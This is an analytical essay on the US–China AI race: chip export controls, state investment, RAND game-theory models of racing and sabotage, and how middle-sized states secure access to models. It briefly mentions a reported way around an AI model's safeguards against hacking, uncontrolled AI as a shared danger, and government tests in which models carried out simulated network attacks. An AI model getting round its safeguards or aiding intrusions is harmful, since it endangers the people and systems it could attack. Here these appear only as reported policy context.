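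In 2025 the American government tightened its controls on chip sales to China and then loosened them. DeepSeek had trained R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first American controls. In April the government required licences to sell the H20, the H800's successor for the Chinese market, which left Nvidia with billions of dollars of unsold stock. By August the government was allowing sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the stronger H200. Supporters of the change argued that Chinese companies would have less reason to pay for Huawei's chips if they could buy Nvidia's.

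That argument assumes that the country that is behind will act like a group of customers. Beijing acted more like a state worried about its security when it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 chip in 2025. Once a government has seen a rival cut off its supplies, resuming sales may not persuade it to stop building substitutes.

### Spending more or slowing the rival

The main measures since 2022 show a clear difference between the two governments.

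| Measure | Effect on the state's own investment | Effect on the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American chip controls, October 2022 | None directly, and lost sales for its chip makers | Restricts China's access to advanced chips |
| China's third chip fund, May 2024 | Adds 344 billion yuan | None directly |
| American AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Encourages private investment by loosening rules | Seeks tighter enforcement of chip controls |
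| American licence order for Claude models, June 2026 | None | Cut off foreign users, including allies |
| China's electronics plan, September 2026 | Directs money to every stage of chip production | None directly |
| China's draft AI export controls, October 2026 | None | Would limit the transfer of some Chinese technology |

The United States, which leads in AI models, has mostly tried to slow China and left the spending to companies, while China has mostly spent public money. But the United States also spends public money where it is behind. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, because most advanced chips came from Taiwan. Public spending therefore seems to depend on a state's position in a particular input, rather than its rank in the AI race as a whole.

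According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export controls cover 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, but exempt anything already public. The draft suggests that Beijing thinks some of its technology is worth protecting, since a country that is behind has little reason to guard what its rival can already do better. The commerce ministry also gave preventing misuse as a reason for the controls.

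*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that investing at the frontier is likely to preserve a lead better than controls, which have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. It also notes that Chinese developers can still rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. But a lead in AI may matter most within a few years, and controls that eventually fail could still work for that long.

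### A game of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, models the United States and China racing towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can replace people at most work. In the model, their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other to slow it down, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

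Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and weapons that could upset the military balance. Each addition makes the conflict worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up and threaten both sides, such as misuse or AI that nobody controls.

The model starts by assuming a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The sabotage therefore follows from the chosen payoffs and is not evidence of what governments will do. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although American companies make most of the investment decisions and often oppose controls that cost them sales.

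An earlier RAND model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), shows how much depends on the payoffs. Each country either develops AI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. Being first is worth *A* and being second *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a cost *c* from the added danger. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances, but one that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with a probability of only *x*. Both are certain to accelerate if

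(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 16. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, both accelerate and can expect 50 each, although they could have expected 60 each at the normal pace. If it lowers each payoff by 20, it is stable for both to hold back, but it is also stable for both to accelerate, because a country that holds back alone still faces the danger.

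The two countries in this model are equal, so neither leads. Suppose instead that one leads and wins 70% of the time when both move at the same pace. Accelerating alone raises the leader's chance to 85%, while a laggard that accelerates alone raises its chance from 30% to 50%. Accelerating alone therefore adds 12 to the leader's expected payoff and 16 to the laggard's. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 14, the leader would hold back as long as the laggard did. With these numbers, however, the laggard accelerates because its gain exceeds its loss, and the leader follows because it then faces the danger either way.

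Both models also assume that the players understand their situation. The missile gap shows how badly a state can misread it, and an error in a race for decisive weapons could start a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr therefore proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Arbel and Tokson add that each side takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent, so a state that races can turn the other into the rival it feared.

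### States that do not try to be first

Most states cannot seriously compete for first place. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that covers a whole run today would cover only 7% of one three years from now.

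*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) concludes that there are two contests. The United States and China compete to build the best models, while other states need AI that is good enough for their purposes and can get it without building it. Open models usually come close to the frontier within months, so these states can leave the cost of research to others and spend their money on data centres, training and adoption. High fixed costs drive them away from the frontier, as the discouragement effect predicts, but they still invest in AI.

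The leader can cut off countries that rely on its models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Foreigners regained access to Fable on 1 July. The reported reason for the order was a way around the models' safeguards against hacking, not any country's rank. Still, businesses and governments in allied countries lost a service they depended on without warning.

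Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny other countries its GPS signal, and that possibility alone led Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. Together with Russia's system, these cost tens of billions of dollars. But a navigation system stays useful for many years, whereas a frontier model loses most of its value within a year or two. A country that built its own model would have to keep paying for new ones, at rising prices.

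Open models offer some protection, because a state that has downloaded one can keep using it. But they are weakest at the tasks that matter most for security. British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best Chinese open model, Kimi K3, completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished the attack six or seven times in ten. China could also stop releasing its best models.

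Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computing power to run models, open models as a reserve, and research shared among neighbouring countries. The guarantees may come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American terms in return for access, much like the bargains between leaders and laggards described earlier. A middle-sized state has more to offer if it controls something the leaders need, as the Netherlands controls the machines that print the most advanced chips. For many states, investing in an indispensable part of the supply chain may make them more secure than building a national model that is always a year behind.
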